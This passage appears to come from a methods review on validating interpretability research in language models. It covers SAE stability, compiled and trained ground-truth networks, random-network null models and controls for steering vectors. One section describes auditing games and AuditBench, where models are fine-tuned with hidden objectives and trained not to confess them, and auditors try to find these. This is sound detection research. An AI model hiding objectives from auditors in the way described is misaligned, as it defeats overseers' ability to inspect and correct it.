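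By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42% of them in Pythia-160M, and SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30% in Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. An older type of SAE was more stable, and within a type, larger SAEs overlapped less.

A feature found in only one SAE can still look convincing. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of when it would be active. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that another SAE would contain the same feature.

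SAEs can also agree because they started from the same seed. Another group had matched features between SAEs for neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that all of those SAEs had started from the same seed, so the matches probably depended partly on the shared seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less pessimistic results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their experiments, the features that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording, but together they covered subspaces that did recur. Two SAEs can learn features that span the same plane in activation space but point in different directions within it, which is a case of the non-identifiability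 discussed earlier. An intervention on the whole plane may be easier to reproduce than one on a single feature.

The network is also the product of one training run. Retraining a large language model costs too much for most researchers, so they have much less evidence about how results vary between training runs. They can afford smaller amounts of extra training. Zolfaghari trained Gemma-2-2B on correct and incorrect answers with three seeds, and in each case a linear probe could separate the two versions perfectly by the second layer.

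This consistency needs careful interpretation. A control experiment by Zolfaghari showed that the extra training left a strong trace in the activations regardless of what the training data contained, although this trace was largely distinct from the one linked to incorrect answers. A researcher who trains one honest model and one dishonest model can collect thousands of activations from each but still has only one network per condition, so any accidental difference between the two networks will appear in all of the activations.

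Even retraining with the same seed may not reproduce a network. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a common training step adds numbers in an unpredictable order, unlike the steps that run the finished model. Versions of a model can also differ. Extra training can alter self-repair, for instance, and two companies that serve a model under the same name may store its weights at different precisions.

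### What one network can support

The number of networks a researcher needs depends on how general her claim is.

| Claim | What has to vary |
|---|---|
| The intervention had this effect on this prompt | Nothing, if the set-up is deterministic |
| It has this effect on prompts of a certain kind | Prompts, chosen to represent that kind |
| This direction represents the property in this network | Prompts, the data used to find the direction, and the method's seed |
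| This kind of training produces the mechanism | Training runs with different seeds |
| Language models in general work this way | Models that different developers trained separately |

The first three claims require only one network, and sometimes they are enough. A developer checking a model before release cares about that model, so it doesn't matter whether another training run would have produced the same mechanism. Biologists are rarely in this position because they study a cell line to learn about other cells or patients.

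Claims about language models in general are much harder to support. A model and its instruction-tuned version share most of their training, so finding the same circuit in both is weaker evidence than finding it in two models from different developers. Even models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text. A single well-tested case can still refute the claim that no network has a particular mechanism.

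## Testing methods on networks with known answers

Repeating an experiment on more prompts, seeds and networks shows how stable a result is, but a method can give the same wrong answer every time. To check whether it is right, researchers need a case where they already know the answer, called the ground truth. Biologists have few such cases, because they can't build a cell in which they know every mechanism.

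Neural network researchers can come much closer than chemists to testing a method against a known answer. They can write an algorithm into the weights, generate activations from features they chose, or train a model to have a behavior for others to discover. They can also make networks that have learned nothing, to check what results a method gives when there is nothing to find. A chemist has to validate each probe for its own target, but these tests assess the method that produces the interventions, before anyone uses it on a network they don't understand. The value of the tests depends on how closely the built networks resemble ordinary ones.

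### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Users write the code in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations change each position in a text separately, as an MLP layer does, and others gather information from several positions, as an attention head does.

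One example network calculates what fraction of the characters so far are x's. Miller and colleagues used a tiny network that does the same task to compare ablation methods. Given "xacx", the MLP layer marks each x with a 1 and every other character with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr produces such a network in six steps:

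1. It traces the program to find out which operations depend on which others.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns the parts to layers so that each one runs after those it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable.
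6. It writes out the weights.

The residual stream of the finished network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current character is an x, and one holds the answer. A researcher who ablates the x dimension knows exactly what she removed, so she can tell whether a method describes it correctly.

Tracr networks are much tidier than ordinary ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*). A method might therefore succeed on them only because it never has to separate overlapping features. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a step that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition. Gupta and colleagues object that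 compression leaves the structure unchanged, so components that did nothing before it still do nothing.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train a new network to run the same algorithm as a compiled one. They assign each working part of the compiled network to a component of the new network, which also has spare components. During training, they take the activations of matching parts in both networks from one run, copy them into another run, and penalise the new network if its output differs from the compiled one's. Geiger and colleagues had developed this method, called interchange intervention training.

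It has a loophole, because it never intervenes on the spare components. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in component A, and its output is the sum of three components:

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x

The output is correct for every x because B and C cancel. Copying A from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives 17, which is also correct. But copying only B gives 9 instead of 5. B and C can both affect the output, although the supposed circuit contains only A.

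Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole with a strict version that also swaps the activations of spare components and penalises any change in the output. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation input. The full collection contains 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

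Because the circuits were known, the researchers could settle a comparison that earlier work had left unclear. They tested five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). A fast gradient-based approximation did badly in its basic form, but a refined version that averages gradients at several points was a strong competitor to ACDC. Without ground truth, the researchers could only have compared how well each method's circuits reproduced the behaviour, which a wrong circuit can also do.

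These networks resemble ordinary ones more closely than compiled networks do. Their weights have a more natural distribution, and when Gupta and colleagues ablated the components that ACDC had rejected in 11 tasks, the resulting accuracies tracked those of normally trained networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracies did. But each model performs only one small task and has too few features to show superposition. The strict training also discourages redundancy because it penalizes spare components that could change the answer. A search method could therefore do well on these models and still fail on a language model with several pathways to the same answer.

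Nobody can directly check whether a method that works on networks with known answers also finds the right circuit in a real-world transformer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for such a model, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes continuing concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer.

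### Synthetic activations with known features

To test whether SAEs find the right features, researchers don't need a working network at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations directly from 3,200 random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. Each list of activations was

x = b₁c₁t₁ + b₂c₂t₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀t₃₂₀₀

Each t is the direction of a true feature, b is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and c is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. In one setting all features were equally common, and in the other their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, since the frequencies of features in real models vary widely.

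The team trained four SAE designs, all with the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features. TopK keeps a fixed number of directions active for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold that a direction must pass to count as active, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes.

They judged each SAE by two numbers. If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x and x̄ is the average of x, then

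explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

The reconstruction score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Recovery is the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for instance, matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When feature frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%.

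A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct activations from the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it and accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Repeatedly adding the direction closest to what remains, until 20 are in use, would leave less than a tenth of the squared length. An SAE can't search this carefully because it chooses all its directions in one step, but a good reconstruction doesn't require the true features.

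In the varied setting, Korznikov and colleagues used frequencies at which the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss the rarest half with almost no loss of explained variance. The SAEs did recover mainly the most common features. This would matter to someone looking for a feature linked to a rare but dangerous behaviour.

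The synthetic features occurred independently of each other, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues think realistic correlations would only make the task harder, and they repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. TopK still did best. With 20 active directions, its average cosine with the true features was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. The other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.44, even though they explained 77% to 84% of the variance.

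### Partly random autoencoders on real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test on real activations. An SAE has two sets of weights. The encoder decides how strongly each direction is present, and the decoder contains the directions themselves. They trained three baselines in which one set was partly or wholly random:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, and the SAE learns only when to use each one.
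- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move from its random starting point, but only as far as a cosine of 0.8, or about 37 degrees.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which texts activate each direction. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the directions.

If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had found real features, normal SAEs should beat these baselines easily. The main comparison used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 directions each, and it covered explained variance and three other scores.

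The interpretability score measures whether a short description predicts when a direction is active. One language model reads up to 15 texts that activate the direction strongly and describes what they have in common. Another uses that description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the direction. The score is the second model's accuracy. Half of the new texts activate the direction, so random guessing would score 0.5. The baselines scored 0.87 and the normal SAE 0.90.

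Sparse probing tests whether a single direction tracks a known concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. The researcher picks the direction whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a linear probe on that direction alone. The normal SAE scored 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the best baseline and 0.5 for guessing.

Causal editing measures whether changing a few directions alters one fact without altering related ones. For example, a researcher might transfer part of the SAE's description of "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it preserves the others. The best baseline scored 0.73, slightly above the normal SAE's 0.72.

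The best baseline was not the same in every test, however. The table gives averages over three training runs of BatchTopK.

| Score | Normal SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the normal SAE on every score. The frozen decoder came close on sparse probing but did much worse at causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Normal SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two scores, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The claim that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong, although many gaps are surprisingly small.

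The soft-frozen decoder, the baseline with the best editing score, is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any starting direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is far below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so the SAE almost certainly can't represent that feature exactly. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that point. Random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training could turn each direction a long way towards a real feature. Even with the limit tightened to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31, causal editing fell only to 0.68.

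The editing scores from the other two layers provide little evidence either way. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact but fail to change the intended one. Normal SAEs and baselines all scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on these layers, so the normal SAEs barely improved on making no change.

Sparse probing has a different weakness. It chooses from tens of thousands of directions, and some will correlate with a concept by chance, which probably explains why random directions did so well. Picking the best of many ablations has the same problem.

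TopK's baselines were competitive on real activations too. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK succeeded on synthetic data because the set-up was simplified. They may be right, but the comparison can't establish this, because scores that fail to separate learned features from partly random ones can't show whether TopK found Gemma's real features. They present the results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs in general, and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each score separately.

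### Networks that have learned nothing

A null model is a network or method built to lack the mechanism in question. The simplest is a network with the same architecture as the one being studied but with random weights. Any explanation that depends on what the original network learned should not hold for the random one.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) made this test well known by comparing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's prediction, from trained and random networks. Maps from ordinary gradients differed considerably between the two, but maps from a popular variant called guided backpropagation stayed much the same, so guided backpropagation failed the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) explain the reasoning behind the test with the example of an edge detector. It produces attractive outlines of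 whatever is in a picture, but the outlines would be the same for any network, so they reveal nothing about how a particular network works.

Yona and Greenfeld object that the images may have caused this result. A handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture. If a random network responds to the digit at all, its map should highlight the digit, and so should a trained network's map. The two maps would then agree even if the method had no fault.

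They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the image. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The maps from the random network covered both photographs, while those from the trained network covered only the relevant one. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed on these tasks. This reverses the original verdict on guided backpropagation, but it also makes the test less useful, because it can't help anyone choose between two methods that both pass.

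A similar dispute concerns SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which words in a text had activated each feature. The accuracy scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

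The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each token's share of the activity. A feature that responds only to "river" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has H = 3. In the trained models H rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random ones it stayed low. A feature for a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even though the network has learned nothing. But a high H isn't proof of abstraction either, because H was also high in the control, where there were no consistent words to respond to.

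### What random networks still contain

An SAE that finds word features in a random network may not be making a mistake. Suppose the activations entering a random layer are x = Wf, with feature directions W and strengths f as before. If the layer multiplies x by random weights R, the result is

Rx = (RW)f

Only the directions change, and the list f stays the same. Any one word is rare in ordinary text, so f is mostly zeros, which is the kind of list an SAE is trained to find. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs might be faithfully describing this simple computation. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in their toy experiments the structure seemed to survive these steps and perhaps became clearer.

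The test should therefore be more useful where the interesting concepts are not already present in the input. In chess, for example, no single piece or square indicates a knight fork, so a network has to compute it. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones.

How trained and random networks compare also depends on which score researchers use. *SAEBench* (2025) trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-1B before the model was trained, when its weights were random, and after. The trained model's SAE did far better on sparse probing but only slightly better on the interpretability score. It did worse on a test of whether ablating a few features affects the linear probe for one concept without affecting the probes for others. The large difference in sparse probing is hard to interpret because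 part of it came from the network and not from the SAE. A linear probe that reads all the activations at once was right 94% of the time in the trained model and 84% in the random one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. The researcher applies her method to the trained network and to B random ones, and counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

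p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper applied this to linear probes that predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. Layers that didn't may still contain the information. Even a random network gives each word its own consistent activations, so a linear probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews. Comparing with random networks shows how much training added, while comparing with guessing also counts information already in the text.

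For a third property, the latitude and longitude of places, the paper used a different null model. It tried to predict location from the activations of Pythia-160M, and compared the trained model with one that had random layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. This comparison tested whether the layers after the embeddings contributed, whereas randomising the whole model would have tested whether it had learned geography at all.

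Random networks are a stricter test for methods that claim to find a whole algorithm. Sutter and colleagues fitted an algorithm to random networks using flexible maps. This result can't be excused on the grounds that random networks retain information from the input, because the claim was about what the network computes.

### Planted behaviours and the traces they leave

Compiled networks and synthetic activations are small or artificial, so researchers also plant answers in full-sized language models. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and an auditor tries to discover it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the team uses fine-tuning, a limited amount of extra training, to give the model the behaviour and teach it not to reveal what it has learned. Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden objective this way,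 and others have since planted secret knowledge. A tool's score is its uplift, which is how much better the auditor does with the tool than without it.

*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 such models, whose behaviours range from subtle to obvious. An AI agent audited each model with different sets of tools. Several tools that had done well in separate tests did not help the agent. It did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which require only that model's outputs. Tools that examine the model's activations sometimes helped, but less.

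Auditors' success also depended heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. Behaviours planted through synthetic documents were easier to find than those planted through demonstrations, and training models more effectively not to confess made the behaviours harder to find. An auditor's success rate therefore partly reflects the planting method, and researchers can't tell which method, if any, resembles how behaviours arise in ordinary training.

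Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect from a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves a recognisable mark, which appears when a researcher runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. In Zolfaghari's control experiment, extra training also left a strong trace, whatever the data contained. A tool could therefore win an auditing game by detecting the subject of the extra training, yet miss a behaviour that developed gradually alongside everything else the model learned.

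The results from *AuditBench* suggest that such traces don't always make the game easy, since tools that could examine activations did worse than tools that couldn't. But this may only be because the agent used the activation tools badly, or because those tools weren't designed to compare two versions of a model. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours transfers to natural ones, and cites Szablewski and colleagues (2026) for the finding that results can vary significantly with the training method.

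Researchers can reduce the problem by withholding the original model, because an auditor who has only the fine-tuned version can't subtract the original from it. They can also include null models, which receive the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless material. If a tool reports a hidden objective in those too, it is detecting the fine-tuning rather than an objective.

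## Controls, independent confirmation and success on tasks

A null model tests a method, but a researcher who uses that method to steer a particular model also has to test the intervention itself. Chemists have two rules for this kind of test. They compare a probe with an inactive control, which should lack the probe's effect on the target, and with an orthogonal probe, which should act on the same target but have different side effects. Trying a second intervention on a network takes only another run, but it is hard to find one that differs from the first in the right way.

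### What an inactive control can lose

*Controls for chemical probes*, a page on the Chemical Probes Portal, describes an inactive control as likely, but not guaranteed, to share the probe's off-targets. Lee and Schapira checked this for four unrelated probes in *The Promise and Peril of Chemical Probe Negative Controls* (2021). In some cases, the control was inactive against as many as 80% of the probe's known off-targets.

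This happens because chemists often make controls by adding a methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens, where it stops the molecule from fitting into its target. The same group can also stop the molecule from fitting into other proteins. Lee and Schapira examined the structures of 90 pairs of unrelated proteins that bind the same molecule. They estimated that a methyl group placed to block binding to one protein would also block binding to the other in about half the cases.

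Suppose a probe stops cells from dividing and its control does not. A biologist will be inclined to credit the target, but the control may have failed because it no longer acts on the off-target that was really responsible. Say she starts out thinking that the two explanations are equally likely, and the control has lost a fraction f of the off-target activities that could be responsible. If the target is responsible, the control is certain to have no effect. If an off-target is responsible, the control has no effect with probability f. After the experiment, the probability that the target is responsible is

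1 / (1 + f)

A perfect control has f = 0, which raises the probability to 100%. At f = 0.5 the probability is 67%, and at f = 0.8 it is 56%, only slightly higher than before the experiment.

An effect that the control shares with the probe is easier to interpret. Even if the control has lost other activities besides the one at the target, a shared effect is evidence that the target isn't responsible, as it was for LY294002 and LY303511, provided the control is inactive at the dose used. A control may still bind the target weakly, so it has a maximum dose, as a probe does. Sharp, Martella and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating fragment-based screening with targeted protein degradation and genetic rescue*, made a control for a molecule that binds eIF4E, a protein that helps cells start making other proteins. The two molecules differ only in how their atoms are arranged around one carbon. K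 is 0.09 μM for the active molecule and 3 μM for the control, so the control binds about 33 times more weakly. By the simple formula for binding, the active molecule would occupy 77% of the protein at 0.3 μM and the control 9%, but at 3 μM they would occupy 97% and 50%.

An inactive control compound can lose a probe's off-target effects along with its effect on the target, so Lee and Schapira think it better practice to confirm a result with two chemically unrelated probes. The "rule of two" from Sterling and colleagues accepts either a second unrelated probe or an inactive control.

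### Three controls for a steering vector

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each steering direction was a difference of averages. Raj chose the layer and dose on one set of questions, accepting only doses that kept the loss of accuracy on three standard benchmarks within a set limit, then tested both unchanged on new questions. Every question had two possible answers. The gain was the change in the average probability of the relevant answer, counted as positive when it moved the intended way. Across 109 settings, the average gain was 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144).

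Raj then replaced the learned directions with three kinds of control.

| Control | What it shares with the learned direction | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of matched size | Length | Any push of that size changes the answers |
| Shuffled labels | The example pairs and the averaging, but each pair is reversed with probability ½ | The examples or the procedure produce the effect whatever the labels |
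| Random direction of matched disruption | The amount by which it changes the model's predictions on prompts about the other six behaviours | Any direction that disturbs the model this much changes the answers |

All three controls had average gains near zero. The third is stricter than the first, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Raj measured disruption by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

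KL = Σ p(z) log(p(z) / q(z))

where p(z) is the probability of the next token z without steering and q(z) its probability with steering. KL is zero if steering changes nothing. For small doses, KL is approximately ½c²vᵀFv, where c is the dose, v the direction and F a table of how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the activations. Fixing the length of v leaves vᵀFv free to vary, so a random direction of matched size may be a much weaker dose.

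Raj concludes that the effect is specific to the learned directions, but does not infer that any of them is the model's unique mechanism for its behaviour. This caution is right because the controls compare the learned direction with directions that are mostly unrelated to the behaviour. An untested direction might work equally well, as Venkatesh and Kurapath found for other traits. The learned direction may also work through a related feature. If the sycophantic answers were also more cheerful, the learned direction will encode both sycophancy and cheerfulness, while a random direction will encode neither. The random direction therefore has an extreme form of the fault that Lee and Schapira found in chemical controls. Because f is close to 1, the control provides almost no evidence about which of the two features is responsible.

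A better control would produce the suspected side effect without affecting the target. The researcher could compute a direction from pairs of answers that differ in cheerfulness but are equally sycophantic, then steer with it at the same level of disruption. She can do this for every rival explanation she thinks of, which a chemist can't do by moving methyl groups, but these controls don't rule out explanations she hasn't thought of.

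### Controls that keep the target

Shuffling the labels can also go wrong in the opposite way. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and compared the learned direction with 960 control directions, all matched for disruption on unrelated prompts. The score was the difference between the logits of two answers. The learned direction changed it by 4.23 on average.

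| Control directions (320 of each) | Typical size of cosine with the learned direction | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 | Effect exceeded by 5% of them | Number that beat the learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most | 0.34 | 8% | 3.84 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.58 | 25% | 4.12 | 4 |

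The four shuffled directions that beat the learned one were similar to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Across all the shuffled directions, the rank correlation between the effect and the cosine with the learned direction was 0.94.

Shuffling the labels can leave much of the original direction intact. Suppose 100 pairs of examples give the same difference in activations, and coin tosses reverse 45 of them. The average is then a tenth of the original difference but points the same way. Scaling it up to match the original dose recovers the original steering vector.

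Real pairs don't agree this well, and Luo and colleagues worked out how much the agreement matters. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and u a vector of length 1 along the average of all n differences. The part of a shuffled direction that lies along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢ · u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The shuffled direction as a whole has a length of about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the typical cosine,

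A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

The number of pairs cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. Here A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. In simulations of 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the typical cosine was at least 0.44, though all the models were from the Qwen family.

A control that still contains the target makes a specific effect look nonspecific. The learned direction passed a preset test against the first two kinds of control but narrowly failed against shuffled labels (corrected p = 0.016, threshold 0.01). Luo and colleagues accept this result because a shuffled direction may legitimately resemble the original and because the test remains valid if the labels within each pair are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. They recommend publishing the cosines with the p-value so readers can see what the comparison could distinguish.

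They also ran what biologists call a positive control, to check that a direction could pass the test at all. In this later experiment, directions that made models continue English text in French passed every part of the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But neither result held in a sensitivity analysis that slightly weakened the test's assumptions.

### Whether random directions are inert

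Random directions can have substantial effects, although researchers often treat them as placebos because they point almost at right angles to the learned direction. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, one random direction in 20 changed the score by at least 2.35, more than half the effect of the learned direction. There is also evidence that random directions can alter a model's safety behaviour. Ong and colleagues found almost no effect from random directions when a language model rated whole answers, so the size of the effect probably depends on the dose and on how sensitive the score is.

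The average effect of random directions can be near zero even when individual directions have large effects, because those that raise a score cancel those that lower it. The average for shuffled labels is even less informative, because about half of the shuffled directions point away from the original. Researchers need to look at the spread of effects, which takes many controls. If none of B control directions beats the learned one, the p-value is 1/(1 + B), and a standard correction for three kinds of control multiplies it by three. With 100 controls of each kind, the lowest possible corrected p-value would have been 0.030, so Luo and colleagues used 320, which lowers the minimum to 0.0093. Raj used 20 of each kind per setting and treats the individual comparisons as descriptive.

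### When two methods count as independent

Suppose each of two orthogonal probes has a 20% chance of producing the effect through some off-target. The chance that both do so is 4% if these chances are independent, but 20% if both probes act on the same off-target.

Very different methods for finding directions in a network can still depend on the same data. If all the French sentences contain accented letters, as in the earlier example, a difference of averages and a linear probe will both pick up the accents. If each method finds the sum of a direction for French and an equally long, perpendicular direction for accents, the two results have a cosine of 1 with each other but only 0.71 with the direction for French. Their agreement shows only that both methods described the same flawed examples consistently.

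Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, looked for the directions that separate correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 language models. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and tested the result with three causal methods:

- Steering along the direction changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.
- Erasing the direction reduced a classifier's ability to recognise correct answers to chance.
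- DAS found that at most five dimensions carried the effect.

The three methods address different questions, and Cho and colleagues call them complementary. But all three used the same labels and activations from the same part of the network, so any other difference between TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers could have affected all of them. The erasure result shows only that a classifier depends on the direction, not that the model does.

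Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length and some other surface features, but they learned more by testing linear probes on other sets of questions. They measured performance by the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. On TruthfulQA the probes scored 0.80 to 0.97. Probes trained on one set and tested on another scored only 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Much of what the first probes had learned was therefore specific to one set of questions, and a second method fitted to that set would not have revealed this.

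| What two methods share | Error that their agreement can hide |
|---|---|
| Labels | Another property that always accompanies the label |
| Prompts | An effect that occurs only with that wording or subject |
| Layer and position | Information that is present there but that the network doesn't use |
| Type of intervention | An effect of pushing activations outside their natural range |
| Score | A bias in the test or in the model that judges the answers |

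Independence is a matter of degree, and a researcher gains more of it by changing the factors listed in this table than by changing the algorithm. For instance, she could ask someone else to write new examples and then, instead of steering, ablate the heads that supposedly read the feature. An SAE is independent of the labels because its training doesn't use any, but she loses some of that independence if she uses the same labelled examples to choose which SAE direction to test.

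### Rescue experiments

Biologists can avoid looking for a second compound by giving cells a mutant version of the target protein that still does its job but that the probe can't bind. The probe still reaches all its off-targets in these cells, so if the cells recover, the original effect must have depended on the target. Lee and Schapira's objection doesn't apply to this test, because both experiments use the same molecule.

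*Rapid generation of drug-resistance alleles at endogenous loci using CRISPR-Cas9 indel mutagenesis* describes two conventional ways to find a drug-resistant mutant of a suspected target. Researchers can put many random mutants of the target into cells and see which cells survive the drug. They found versions of the protein BCR-ABL that resist the leukaemia drug imatinib this way, but the method requires the right amount of the mutant protein in each cell. Researchers can also expose ordinary cells to a drug for a long time and sequence the survivors, but some may survive for a reason unrelated to the target, such as making more of the pumps that remove the drug.

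*From Phenotypic Hit to Chemical Probe* gives an example of the second approach. In 2012, Kapoor's group used a cancer cell line that mutates quickly because it is bad at repairing its DNA. They grew cells from it that resisted BI 2536, a molecule already known to inhibit the protein PLK1. The researchers sequenced several resistant populations and sorted them into groups, and PLK1 was the only gene with mutations in more than one group. This approach only works for molecules that kill cells, since otherwise resistant cells have no advantage.

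Rescue can also show which part of a protein matters. Sharp and colleagues destroyed the cells' own eIF4E and supplied mutants damaged at one or both of two sites where other proteins attach. The results suggested that a drug would have to disrupt both sites to affect the cells strongly, which the team could not have learned from their molecule's K of 0.09 μM.

A researcher studying a network can attempt a rescue within a single run. She steers at one layer, then goes to a later layer and restores only the supposed target feature to its unsteered value. If h and h′ are the later layer's activations without and with steering, and t is a direction of length 1 for the feature, she continues the run with

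h″ = h′ − ((h′ − h) · t)t

A researcher can undo the steering's change along one direction and leave its other effects in place. If the model's normal answer returns, the steering depended on that direction. As a comparison, she can undo an equally large part of the change along a different direction, which should not bring the normal answer back.

Restoring the feature is easier than finding a resistant protein, but the test depends on how she chose the feature's direction, t. If she took t from the same examples as the steering vector, the two may be nearly the same, in which case the "rescue" just undoes the steering. If the steering vector has a cosine of 0.9 with t, cancelling the part along t at the steering layer removes 81% of the vector's squared length. She therefore needs to find t from independent evidence. Because of superposition, restoring one feature also partly restores any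 others that overlap with it. The formula also requires the two runs to have the same text so far, so it suits a one-word answer better than a long reply.

Goyal and Daumé describe a similar check by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed a property from a model's activations and then put it back. If the removal had damaged the model in some other way, restoring the property would not have brought back the original behaviour.

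### How often researchers report controls

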